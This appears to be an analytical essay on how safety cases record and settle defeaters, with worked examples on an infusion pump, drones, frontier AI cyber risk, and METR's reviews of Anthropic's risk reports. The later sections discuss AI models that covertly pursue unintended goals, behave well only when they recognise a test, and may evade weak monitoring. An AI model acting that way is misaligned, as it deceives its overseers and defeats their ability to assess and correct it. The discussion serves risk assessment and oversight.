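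A team can turn such disagreement into a rough estimate of what everyone has missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two reviewers each find 10 flaws in the pump's safety case, and that 4 of these are the same. The second reviewer has then found 4 of the first reviewer's 10 flaws, or 40%. If she finds 40% of all flaws, the case contains about

*10 × 10 / 4 = 25*

flaws. Together the reviewers have found 16, so about 9 remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Some flaws are obvious to everybody, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low.

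*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* uses Greenwell's classification of fallacies, which has 18 kinds in three groups, as one of its seven categories. The examples below, all for small drones, show how widely a reviewer has to look.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | The battery will not fail if it works correctly |
| Context | Strong wind drains the battery faster than expected |
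| Validity of evidence | Tests of the maximum wind speed left out turbulence |
| Requirements | The diagnostics do not cover the communications system |
| Structure | The transmitter has no backup |
| Adversary | Somebody deliberately jams the radio |
| Uncertainty | Random turbulence prevents the drone from avoiding an obstacle |

The researchers who built the taxonomy searched publications from 2004 to 2024 and added arguments from their own work on drones, collecting six safety arguments from ten papers. Two of the researchers coded the defeaters independently, then discussed the codes until they agreed. The team often found partial assurance cases that mentioned no defeaters and had to leave them out. We can therefore learn little from published cases about how engineers handle conflicts, and the six arguments are hardly representative.

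The categories also overlap. The taxonomy's example of the gambler's fallacy is the argument that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well. Strictly, the gambler's fallacy is the belief that past spins of a roulette wheel affect the next one. A hundred good flights are some evidence of safety, though not enough, so "hasty generalisation", another of the 18 kinds, fits at least as well. Two reviewers could recognise the same flaw and label it differently, and a study that compared only their labels would overstate their disagreement.

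One of the 18 kinds is "ignoring the counter-evidence", for example by arguing that a drone is safe because it passed its standard tests, without mentioning failures in use. The pump manufacturer would make this mistake if it cited its bench tests and left out report F. The taxonomy gives reviewers a name for the mistake and a reason to look for it. It does not cover how often teams make the mistake or what happened to the defeaters once they were found. It has been applied to one further assurance case, for a system that authorises drone flights, but not yet tested with users.

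### The missing comparison

Experiments on argument formats have not supplied the missing evidence. Adelman and colleagues' test of Toulmin's model was inconclusive. Even a clear result would have been only modest evidence, because the test used magazine articles, which are much shorter than a safety case and give readers no access to a test rig or a maintenance record.

There appears to be no published controlled comparison of safety cases built with and without explicit defeaters. Neither BlackBerry QNX's trial of eliminative argumentation nor Aspen had a comparison group. User trials of dialogue-based review and tests of language models as reviewers concern how people examine a case rather than how a team should build one.

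Researchers could run such a comparison by giving 20 teams the same pump design with a dozen planted flaws, and asking half of them to record and settle defeaters while the others wrote an ordinary safety case. Counting the flaws each team found would test whether defeaters help people notice problems. To test whether defeaters also help people solve problems, the researchers would have to introduce a field report like F late in the project, with a deadline approaching. An independent engineer who knew the right answer could then judge whether each team had investigated the report, left it open or, as NASA did in 1983, closed it by fixing something else.

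## Building a safety case under each view

Nobody can say which view leads to safer systems until somebody runs such a comparison. But a real example from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Steve Barrett and five co-workers, shows how much the builder's work differs between the views. The example expands part of *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which shows how a developer could argue that a model lacks the ability to cause unacceptable harm through cyberattacks.

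### The seven-day claim and its defeaters

The template's top claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. One branch below it concerns conventional attacks and another novel ones. Developers can only test a model on kinds of attack that already exist, so the template relies on monitoring after release for novel ones.

Barrett's team turns this monitoring into an argument with deadlines. The argument's central claim is the seven-day limit from the earlier confidence calculation, which allows one day to detect a new type of attack, five to revise the safety case and one to take the model offline. A side-claim is that no time passes between these steps. The fragment also includes a claim that a novel attack would not cause more than $1 billion of harm in seven days. The details are invented, but the two defeaters are realistic.

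- **D1:** people have launched novel attacks, without AI, that nobody detected for many weeks. This challenges the evidence for one-day detection.
- **D2:** decision-makers under pressure to keep a system online have not followed the shutdown protocol. This challenges the side-claim that a successful test of the protocol represents real conditions.

Barrett's team follows Assurance 2.0, so the case is incomplete until the developer has dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. If D1 is true, the team suggests making the model less able to invent attacks and then collecting new evidence. If D2 is true, it suggests letting an independent authority oversee the shutdown decision.

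The developer might prefer to accept D1. Barrett's team thinks D1 is quite likely to be true. To see what acceptance would involve, the team supposes that the remaining doubt is minor because monitoring does find attacks, only late. This supposition is hard to grant because the claim is that monitoring finds attacks within a day. D1 also weakens the $1 billion claim, which relies on past losses in the seven days after detection and so leaves out any harm done in the weeks before detection. Accepting a residual doubt also requires an estimate of its risk, and the team points out that nobody can readily estimate the harm from attacks that nobody can foresee. The team suggests putting more weight on resilience.

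*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI safety cases from the standpoint of traditional safety engineering. One of its criticisms is that this template supports the claim about novel attacks with evidence but no argument. The expanded version supplies an argument, and D1 and D2 show how much of the claim was open to dispute.

Their broader complaint is that AI developers tend to write a safety case to justify releasing a model they have already trained, whereas in aerospace or nuclear power the case starts with the design and continues until the system retires. The timing matters for D1, for example, because making a model less able to invent attacks may require changing how the developer trains it, which is easier to arrange before training than after.

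### Choosing which defeater to tackle first

Few teams can investigate every defeater at once. Barrett's team proposes an order:

1. Start with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, for example by challenging a reasoning step.
2. Continue with those that would force the largest changes to the system or the argument, because such changes can invalidate work on other parts.
3. Rank the rest by a score.

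*score = (a × P + b × I) / (c × E)*

*P* is the estimated probability that the defeater is true, *I* is how much confidence in the claim would rise if the team refuted the defeater, and *E* is the effort needed to settle it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team chooses the weights *a*, *b* and *c*, which are all 1 in the example.

| | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is true (*P*) | 0.75 | 0.65 |
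| Gain in confidence if refuted (*I*) | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort (*E*) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score | 1.38 | 0.85 |

Multiplying the confidences gives 17% confidence in the seven-day claim at the start, 25% if the developer refutes D1 and 20% if it refutes D2. The developer should therefore investigate D1 first. (The 17% is lower than the 22% calculated earlier because it includes 80% confidence that nothing delays the handovers.)

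The first two steps are sensible, but they leave room for disagreement. Barrett's team judges that neither defeater affects a reasoning step. But D2 challenges a side-claim, and in Assurance 2.0 side-claims justify the reasoning steps, so another team could put D2 first without calculating anything.

The score has more serious problems. *P* is so much larger than *I* that the gain in confidence hardly affects the result. An objection with *P* = 0.9, *I* = 0 and *E* = 0.6 would score 1.5 and rank above D1, although refuting it would add no confidence. Barrett's team notices the difference in scale and advises people to test how sensitive the ranking is to the weights. The team introduces a weight for effort so that developers with few staff can give effort more importance, but this weight can't affect the ranking because it divides every score by the same number.

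The formula also combines the chance that a defeater is true with the benefit of showing that it is false. To find fatal problems early, a developer would do better to estimate how far confidence would fall if the defeater were true, multiply that by *P*, and divide by the effort.

The probabilities in the example are made up. Barrett's team obtained estimates for eight defeaters from the original template by using 50 copies of a language model, GPT-4o mini, each playing an expert such as an economist or a policy analyst. The panel's estimate was 67% for an objection similar to D2, that developers have incentives not to shut a model down. Ten repetitions gave similar results. But copies of one model probably make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people would be.

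The method also assumes that defeaters are independent, though Barrett's team acknowledges that they often are not. For instance, if the developer responds to D1 by weakening the model, a slow shutdown may do less harm and D2 may become less urgent.

### The same defeaters under the other views

A builder willing to reason with unresolved conflicts would enter D1 and D2 as arguments that attack the case. Nobody has answered them, so under Dung's rules both are accepted and the seven-day claim fails, much as it does under Assurance 2.0.

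The views diverge once the developer replies. Suppose it answers D2 by appointing an independent shutdown authority, and replies to D1 that past delays are a poor guide because it now monitors criminal chat groups and receives warnings from other companies' security centres. If nobody disputes these replies, the defeasible reasoner accepts the seven-day claim again. Under the published rules of Assurance 2.0, the reply to D1 only gives a reason to doubt D1's relevance, and the claim stays blocked until somebody shows that the new monitoring is fast enough. The defeasible reasoner can use the claim meanwhile, but she should expect a further objection that attackers who know about the monitoring will try to avoid it, and the claim will fail again once somebody raises it.

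A builder who prefers to contain conflicts would log D1 and D2 and mark every claim that depends on the disputed ones. This would mark the top claim but not the branch on conventional attacks, so evaluators could continue testing that branch. Feakins and colleagues describe a similar tool, the hazard log, which safety engineers use to track hazards and can link to a system for assigning actions. They also describe a "risk owner", who decides whether to accept a remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. For D2, the risk owner should not be one of the developer's executives, because they are the people who might ignore the shutdown protocol and they would be deciding whether to accept that risk.

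Builders who would rather lower their confidence can use a pattern from Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues' (2021) safety case templates for autonomous systems. Builders start with a confidence in the claim, assess the defeaters as additional doubt, and then argue for a new confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues call the calculation "very much a research topic" and expect that people will often need to make a qualitative judgement instead.

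With the numbers from Barrett's team, confidence in the seven-day claim falls from 0.17 to about 0.03 if D1 turns out to be true and the developer cuts the confidence that the evidence gives to one-day detection from 0.6 to 0.1. If the developer instead refutes both defeaters, confidence rises only to 0.28, so a developer who only worked through the list of defeaters would be left with a claim that is probably false. To reach 95%, the seven estimates behind the claim would have to average about 99.3%. Even a developer who intends to settle every defeater therefore has good reason to do the arithmetic early.

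*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved the question of how developers should account for partial or negative evidence about a model's robustness when they accept a risk.

The views also give the builder different stopping points and different work after an update.

| View | When the case is finished | What the builder does when the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve every conflict | Each defeater is refuted, removed by a change or accepted with reasons | Treats affected claims as unsupported until somebody rechecks them |
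| Reason while conflicts stand | Never for good, but the builder can report which conclusions survive on a given date | Adds or removes arguments and recalculates |
| Record and contain | No claim needed for the decision carries a marker | Reviews the log and looks for new conflicts |
| Lower confidence | Confidence reaches a threshold set in advance | Re-estimates how much the old evidence is still worth |

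### What a defeater card records

Whichever view a team takes, the person who has to deal with D1 next year may never have met the person who raised it. *Defeater Cards* offers a form for passing on what that person will need. Its authors, at Iowa State University, reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater. Each card has a version number, a date and a status such as "open", "mitigated" or "residual", followed by six questions. A card for D1 might look like this:

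| Question | What the card asks for | Possible entry for D1 |
|---|---|---|
| What? | Affected claims, description, source | One-day detection and the $1 billion limit; records of past attacks |
| Why? | Rationale, assumptions, severity | Assumes AI-enabled attacks are no easier to detect than earlier ones; high severity |
| Who? | Expertise of the people involved, and any tools | Two specialists in cybersecurity incidents |
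| When? | Trigger, frequency, stage of the system's life | After release, whenever somebody reports a new type of attack |
| Where? | Component and operating conditions | Incident monitoring |
| How? | Mitigation, its reliability and limits, remaining risk | Weaken the model and test it again; harm before detection remains possible |

The Iowa State team tried the cards on two very different systems. One is a small drone that has to detect other aircraft while flying out of its operator's sight. Its safety case assumes that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable. According to the card, badly calibrated sensors can produce related errors, and combining the sensors then amplifies those errors. The problem appeared in 15 of 100 test missions.

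The drone team's remedy is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun. According to the card, some drones can't use this remedy, and a risk of missing another aircraft remains, so the defeater is still open. Readers can also infer from the card that avoiding the sun won't help with radar clutter, which it mentions as another cause. But a card can become inconsistent with its safety case. The article labels the challenged claim G1.2, while the card labels it C3.2 and words it slightly differently.

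The other system is a DNA circuit meant to register the order in which chemical inputs arrive. Laboratory experiments showed timing errors because the designers had derived their tolerances from idealised conditions. After they adjusted the DNA strands and the concentrations, the timing came within 5% of predictions. The card gives the status as "mitigated" but also records that temperature and ageing chemicals can still affect the result, which a one-word status in a spreadsheet would have left out.

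The same researchers designed the cards and wrote up both cases, so the results show that the form fits different systems, but not that it makes those systems safer. They have yet to run user studies. They recommend starting with systems that one team develops and another maintains, since a card can preserve reasons that would otherwise be lost when staff leave. They also found that several published defeaters were too vague to be useful, amounting to "Unless it doesn't work". Filling in the form requires people to explain how something might fail, but it takes considerable time and can't prevent "defeater hacking", where a team documents minor objections thoroughly and omits the serious ones.

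### When the system changes faster than objections can be settled

In traditional engineering, a safety case changes little between design changes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that AI is different because people discover some of a model's abilities only after its release, and a supplier may update a model without notifying the companies that build on it.

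Frequent model updates can make it impossible to finish resolving conflicts. Suppose each update reopens ten settled defeaters and the team can settle two a week. The team then needs five weeks to close the case again, so if the supplier updates the model every four weeks, the case is never closed. Ordering the work well would reveal serious problems sooner, but it would not reduce the total amount of work.

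The seven-day claim raises the same difficulty, because it gives the developer five days to revise the safety case after a new attack. Barrett later led an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case, described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). One round took six people about a day a week each for three months. A developer could rewrite its argument in five days, but could not get it reviewed as thoroughly in that time.

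Someone who insists on resolution can answer that the model should stay offline until the case is closed again. That answer is consistent, and the fragment allows one day for the shutdown. But D2 is an objection to this step. A strict rule protects nobody if managers will not shut down a profitable model, so the builder has to secure the authority to shut the model down before relying on the rule.

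A newer safety case limits the problem by covering less. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents it for an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. The safety claim lasts three months. If the model changes, even from version 2.5 to 2.6, the agent may not add code to the product until somebody has revalidated the case. Whoever builds the case can therefore argue about a fixed version, provided that the company can tell when the supplier changes it. Three months is still short, because an outside review as long as DeepMind's would finish just as the claim expired.

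The builder can also try to reopen fewer defeaters when the system changes. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues include a template for changes to a system, with separate claims that the agreed changes are adequate and that the team implements and deploys them correctly. Together with the triggers and versions on defeater cards, this could let a team recheck only the defeaters that an update affects. This should work well for a new brake sensor, but it will save less work on a large neural network, because developers often can't tell in advance which behaviours an update won't change.

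### When a case can absorb any objection

The robotics case also shows how a builder can keep working while many objections remain open. Its table of defeaters lists each one's status and severity. It rates one objection, that the AI may act faster than its overseers can respond, as "High" and marks it "Acknowledged, unresolved". According to the accompanying text, an open defeater shows where the team needs more evidence or argument and is not a sign that the case will fail.

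That is reasonable for a draft, and this case is explicitly unfinished. Objections have also changed it. The team had inherited the assumption that a company can oversee an AI agent much as it oversees employees. After objections that AI differs from people in speed and volume of output, the team withdrew the assumption and designed stricter controls. But if a company applied the same reasoning to a finished case, it could release a product despite any objection, as long as it listed the objection in the table.

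DeepMind's safety case came closer to this. In it, DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind listed defeaters of its own argument and called them important, but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers found no estimate of the risks and no explanation of why those risks were acceptable. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research, which can fairly leave more questions open.

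The reviewers replied that nobody can accept the residual risks of a case that still has unmitigated defeaters. Taken literally, this is stricter than Assurance 2.0, which permits justified residual doubts. Their objection to the missing justification is more convincing, because without a justification readers can't tell whether a doubt was accepted or ignored.

Feakins and colleagues use the established term "paper safety" for safety cases that only confirm a decision already made. Builders can produce such a case under any of the four views, by accepting a doubt too readily, replying to every objection, extending every deadline or adjusting the probabilities.

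The best protection is to write down in advance what would make the team withdraw its claim. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind's safety case explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. For the seven-day claim, the developer could commit itself to two conditions:

- If monitoring takes more than a day to detect any new type of attack, the developer withdraws the claim.
- If managers fail to take the model offline within a day during an unannounced drill, the developer withdraws the claim.

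The drill should interrupt real customers, because D2 is about what managers do when they lose something by shutting down. The independent authority, rather than the developer, should decide whether either condition has been met.

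## Reviewing a safety case under each view

An authority that can withdraw a claim and a reviewer who has to approve the pump must both first understand the case behind it. The reviewer usually knows less about the system than its developers and may have a lot to read. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs as Judges* that a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. They repeat Tim Kelly's warning that reviewers who have to search for the argument may end up commenting on its presentation.

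### A brief or a debate

The computer scientist Natarajan Shankar has said that a safety case is "a brief, not a debate". A lawyer's brief presents one side's argument and leaves out the discussions that produced it. Assurance 2.0 tends toward this view, since Bloomfield and colleagues treat active defeaters as a temporary stage of development or review.

But a reviewer who sees only the brief can't tell whether the team refuted a doubt or never thought of it. Suppose the pump's finished case contains claim C and the bench tests but doesn't mention the overdose in report F. If a nurse tells the reviewer about the hospital log, the reviewer has to investigate from scratch. She could check the evidence against F right away if the case had kept both.

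The UK Ministry of Defence favoured the debate in Issue 3 of Defence Standard 00-56 (2004). *Computer-assisted safety argument review* (Yuan, Kelly and Xu, 2015) quotes the relevant clause, which calls for people to try to refute the evidence and arguments in a safety case throughout the system's life. "Counter-evidence" means anything they discover that could undermine an argument they had already accepted, so F would count. The safety case should document how the team searches for, records, analyses and acts on counter-evidence.

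Strictly, that only requires documenting the process. A manufacturer could describe an excellent procedure for collecting hospital reports without listing a single report, so a reviewer should ask for the results as well.

Software can serve both purposes by storing the debate separately from the main argument. Bloomfield and colleagues draw defeaters to one side, where readers can isolate them, and keep refuted ones as commentary. But the commentary can be hard to follow because the team may have changed the case in response to the objection. If the manufacturer weakens C to allow rare overdoses, a later reader will find F attached to a claim it no longer contradicts.

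Bloomfield and colleagues suggest either adding a note about the original problem or rewriting the material under the defeater to show why the defeater fails against the new case. The rewritten version is easier to read, but it hides that the objection was once correct, so a reviewer who wants to know how often the team behind the case has been wrong needs the note.

### Reviewing by dialogue

Kelly divides a review into four stages. The reviewer works out what the argument is, checks that its diagram is well formed, checks that the argument is expressed fully enough to assess, and only then tries to defeat it. Yuan and colleagues concentrate on the exchange between the reviewer and the proposer, who defends the safety case. They studied five existing models of dialogue and combined parts of them into a new one, with different moves for each party.

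The proposer begins by using GSN to enter claims, evidence and the links between them. Everything she enters goes into a "commitment store", a record of what she currently stands behind. Only she can add or remove entries. The reviewer then has six moves, and each allows only certain replies.

| Reviewer's move | What it does | Replies open to the proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-argument | Argues for the opposite of a claim | Withdraw the claim or defend it |
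| Resolution demand | Points to commitments that seem to conflict | Withdraw one, or justify the inconsistency |
| Challenge | Asks why the proposer believes something | Justify it, support it with a claim, or withdraw it |
| Question | Asks for a yes or no | Answer, or withdraw the point |
| Query | Asks for information, such as how or what | Supply a claim, some context or an assumption |
| Comment | Makes any other remark | Add to the argument, or comment in return |

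The proposer must answer every move the reviewer makes before handing back the turn, and every branch of her argument must still end in evidence. A separate record contains each thread of moves and replies. The rounds continue until the reviewer accepts or rejects the argument, the proposer withdraws it, or the parties reach a maximum number of rounds, if they agreed on one.

One of the paper's illustrations closely resembles the pump example. One side claims that extensive testing has shown no occurrence of a hazard, and the other replies that an accident database shows one. For the pump, the reviewer would enter F against C, and the manufacturer could defend C with reply L, that the hospital's sensor was faulty. In version 2, the reviewer would next enter the hospital's finding that the manufacturer's meter was the broken instrument. The dialogue sets out the deadlock as a series of moves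 but has no rule for deciding who wins, so the reviewer still has to judge.

A resolution demand applies only to the proposer's own commitments, so the reviewer couldn't use one against C until the manufacturer had added F to its own case. The manufacturer could then keep both C and F by justifying the inconsistency. Rushby would presumably reject that reply in a finished case. Someone who prefers to contain conflicts could accept it as long as the justification had an owner and a review date, which the dialogue rules do not require.

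The software also removes the reviewer's symbol from the diagram as soon as the proposer replies, even if the reply is poor. The thread stays on record and the reviewer gets another turn, but someone who looks only at the diagram might think the matter was settled.

### What the trials found

Yuan and colleagues based the first design partly on interviews with two safety engineers. Four safety engineers and two experts in human–computer interaction then evaluated the first prototype. Two safety engineers tried the third version in sessions of about an hour, each working through a set of tasks as both proposer and reviewer. Both finished without difficulty. One particularly liked seeing the state of the dialogue, and the other liked the history.

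Two more experts in human–computer interaction tested whether a beginner could learn the tool. They performed five small tasks without being allowed to ask questions, explored the software and completed a questionnaire. Their scores averaged 4.3 on a scale from 0 (very poor) to 5 (perfect).

The suggestions are more informative than the scores. The participants wanted a final diagram free of leftovers from the review, which favors the brief. They also wanted the software to show what else a withdrawal affects. If the manufacturer withdraws the only evidence for a claim, the claim stays in the diagram unflagged, whereas the Assurance 2.0 software would mark it as unsupported.

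A few people could use the tool in these trials, but nobody compared it with an ordinary review or counted the flaws, so the trials don't show whether it helps reviewers find more of them. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't guarantee good objections, which depend on the participants' skill.

### The assessor's own case

Bloomfield and Rushby want the assessor to finish by writing a "sentencing statement". It describes her understanding of the system and its issues, her assessment of the safety case, and her decision on whether to deploy the system. They sometimes call the statement the "case about the case". It is a second safety case in that the assessor has her own claim to defend, for instance that the manufacturer's case justifies using this pump on hospital wards.

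Bloomfield and Rushby expect the assessor to understand why the system is supposed to be safe, follow the overall argument and take "deep dives" into areas of particular interest. She doesn't have to rebuild the manufacturer's case or examine every detail. She should say which areas she chose so that the next assessor can look at others, since Greenwell and co-workers found that different reviewers notice different flaws.

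A written statement also makes it harder to approve a case without reading it. QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod work unread, and would have struggled to describe the work's issues in a sentencing statement. A determined assessor could still copy the developer's summary.

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example from Holloway that shows where a deep dive might help. A father wants a safety case before he lets his son's friend Tim drive the boy to a game. He learns that Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for driving safely and has nothing going on that would make him drive worse than usual. All of this may be true, but Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether these are the most important topics and whether they are enough. They would want statistics and known risk factors for young male drivers.

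They would put that material in a separate "theory", which experts assess once and many safety cases can then cite. The assessor of each case only has to check that the theory is suitable and that the developer applied it correctly. This saves a great deal of reading, but a mistake in a popular theory would affect every case that cites it, and individual assessors would have little reason to look for it.

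An assessor could take a more hostile approach and build a case that the pump is unsafe, which would give the safety case the opposing side it normally lacks. If she failed, how much this supported the safety case would depend on how long she had tried and what evidence the manufacturer had let her see.

### A late objection

Suppose the pump's safety case is finished. The hospital weighed the syringe and found that the patient had received the set dose, and the manufacturer used this finding to refute F. Just before the reviewer signs, a nurse points out that the syringe is undated and may be from another day.

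| View | What the reviewer may accept | What the nurse's objection does |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve every conflict | A case in which the team has settled every defeater | C becomes unsupported |
| Reason while conflicts stand | Conclusions that survive the objections on file | F stands again, so C falls |
| Record and contain | Parts that do not depend on a marked claim | C and the top claim get a marker |
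| Lower confidence | A top claim whose confidence passes the agreed threshold | Confidence in C drops slightly |

A reviewer who follows Assurance 2.0 can't sign. She attaches the objection to the claim that the pump gave no overdose that day, which leaves that claim, F and C unsupported. She then has to find out whether the doubt is serious, perhaps from the hospital's waste records. If the records don't help, the manufacturer may propose to accept the doubt as residual, and she has to judge the manufacturer's reasons. Taken literally, the rule that Barrett and the other outside reviewers applied to DeepMind's safety case would not allow her to accept even a residual doubt.

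Because one suspicion can stop an approval, the reviewer also has a duty to the manufacturer. Bloomfield and colleagues allow evaluators to raise a defeater just to get an explanation. A reviewer who does this should say so and withdraw the defeater once she has the explanation.

Under Dung's rules, the nurse's argument defeats the argument from the syringe, and F is accepted again. C is now rejected, which is harsher than "unsupported", because the hospital log counts in full once nothing defeats it. Since the calculation takes seconds, the reviewer should spend her time looking for objections nobody has entered and checking whether the team has left out an attack or drawn an arrow the wrong way.

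A reviewer who contains conflicts rather than resolving them can approve the section on the battery but not the pump itself. She also has to make sure that the log entry for the syringe has an owner, a deadline and a consequence for missing that deadline.

A reviewer who works with confidence has to estimate the chance that the hospital weighed the wrong syringe. If she says 10%, she can combine the two possibilities, using the earlier figures of 0.95 for C without the log and 0.49 with it:

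*0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.49 ≈ 0.904*

With a threshold of 0.9, she could still approve the pump, but not if her estimate had been 11%. Nobody can make such an estimate to within one percentage point, so she should either require a larger margin or send somebody to look for the date.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read 500 pages quickly. Yu and colleagues tested how well four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) review safety cases written in GSN. They expressed established review criteria as formal rules and used the rules to write prompts. The models then reviewed cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing, and the researchers rated the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness.

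DeepSeek-R1 did best, ahead of GPT-4.1, and most of the models were relatively good at reviewing. But their reviews sometimes included nonexistent problems or comments too general to help a developer. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still have to refine the reviews.

The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's models are much more capable, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. The choice of measures matters more, because a review can be coherent, useful and informative and still miss the flaw that causes an accident. To learn how many flaws models miss, researchers would have to plant some or compare the reviews with a list that experts had compiled.

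The AI developer Anthropic has started to publish reviews of this kind. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), the company's model Claude reviews the assessment of whether Anthropic's models might cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend (misalignment). Claude has an unusual conflict of interest. If the assessment is badly wrong and the models are deceptive, Claude's approval is worthless. Its objections are still useful, because people can check a specific objection without trusting Claude.

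### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

People outside the company have reviewed the same assessment. According to a blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report is 186 pages long and raises the company's rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of the evaluation group METR, examines the argument.

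Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

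They therefore accepted the top claim and disputed much of the support for it. Anthropic organises that support into eight claims, which concern, in brief:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. Known misalignment is expected to do little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that is unknown and pervasive is very unlikely.
4. Unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts is expected to do little harm.
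5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from the kind in claim 3.
7. Anthropic has considered the threats thoroughly enough.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately engineers misalignment is low.

METR's reason for agreeing is closest to claim 1. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, so the shared conclusion depends heavily on a claim that Anthropic openly regards as uncertain.

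Claim 3 is an example of what a reviewer can look for in the rest. It is supported by four lines of evidence, two that make hidden misalignment "unlikely" and two that make it "somewhat unlikely". Together they are supposed to make it "very unlikely", which is reasonable if the four fail independently. But one is experience with earlier models and another is an assessment of the current ones, and both could be misleading if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Anthropic also lists this possibility as a limitation.

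#### Accepting the conclusion but not the argument

A reviewer who wants every conflict resolved would refuse to accept the case, even though she agrees with its conclusion. If she attaches METR's objections to the claims about alignment and monitoring, those claims become unsupported, and so does any higher claim that depends on them. This lack of support doesn't imply that the risk is high. She would ask Anthropic to strengthen the disputed claims or write a narrower case based on what the models can't do. METR's best guess would not be enough for her, because it falls well short of an indefeasible judgement.

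Defeasible reasoning fits METR's verdict better. If limited capabilities, alignment and safeguards are three separate arguments for low risk, the conclusion survives the loss of any two, but if Anthropic needs all three in a single argument, losing one defeats it. The reviewer therefore has to establish which structure Anthropic intended and report which argument the conclusion now depends on. Otherwise, readers could take METR's agreement with the conclusion as support for the monitoring.

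Containment is most useful for the next report. A reviewer could let the conclusion stand for the July models and mark the claims about alignment and monitoring as disputed, so that nobody reuses them for a more capable model without first settling the dispute. Hunter and Nuseibeh's labels would then show which later conclusions depend on a disputed claim.

Confidence calculations show why the dispute matters even though it barely affects today's verdict. In a simplified model with invented numbers, a catastrophe happens only if an AI model is able to cause one covertly, it tries to, and the safeguards fail.

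| | Developer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model could do it | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that it would try, if it could | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that the safeguards would then fail | 30% | 80% |
| **Risk now** | 0.003% | 0.04% |
| **Risk if the first chance rises to 50%** | 1.5% | 20% |

If "low" means less than 0.1%, the developer and the reviewer both call the present risk low. Both would call the more capable model's risk too high, but the developer might think a modest improvement would be enough, while the reviewer would want to start again. If the approval recorded only the word "low", they would not discover this disagreement until the more capable model existed.

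METR reached another mixed verdict on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the danger that models speed up AI research itself. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Whether they had crossed it matters even if the risk is low, because a warning is supposed to come before the risk rises.

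#### What outsiders can check

The October review was "relatively lightweight". Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review but did neither. Its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions.

For the November review, METR had much more evidence but could publish less of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied that review, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

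Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but under any of the four views they can't challenge evidence they haven't seen. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. She also points out that AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify.

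Reviewers can at least publish the history of a dispute. While preparing its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR obtained additional evidence, and both METR and Anthropic revised their documents several times. METR (2026) reviewed a later sabotage report after Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions, and judged the adequacy of the information separately from the rigour of the analysis. Judging the two separately lets a developer see whether it needs more evidence or a better argument.

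In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic planned changes, and METR wrote an updated review that anticipated them. METR published both reviews, with an appendix on how they differ. Anthropic could then revise its report without readers losing track of the debate.
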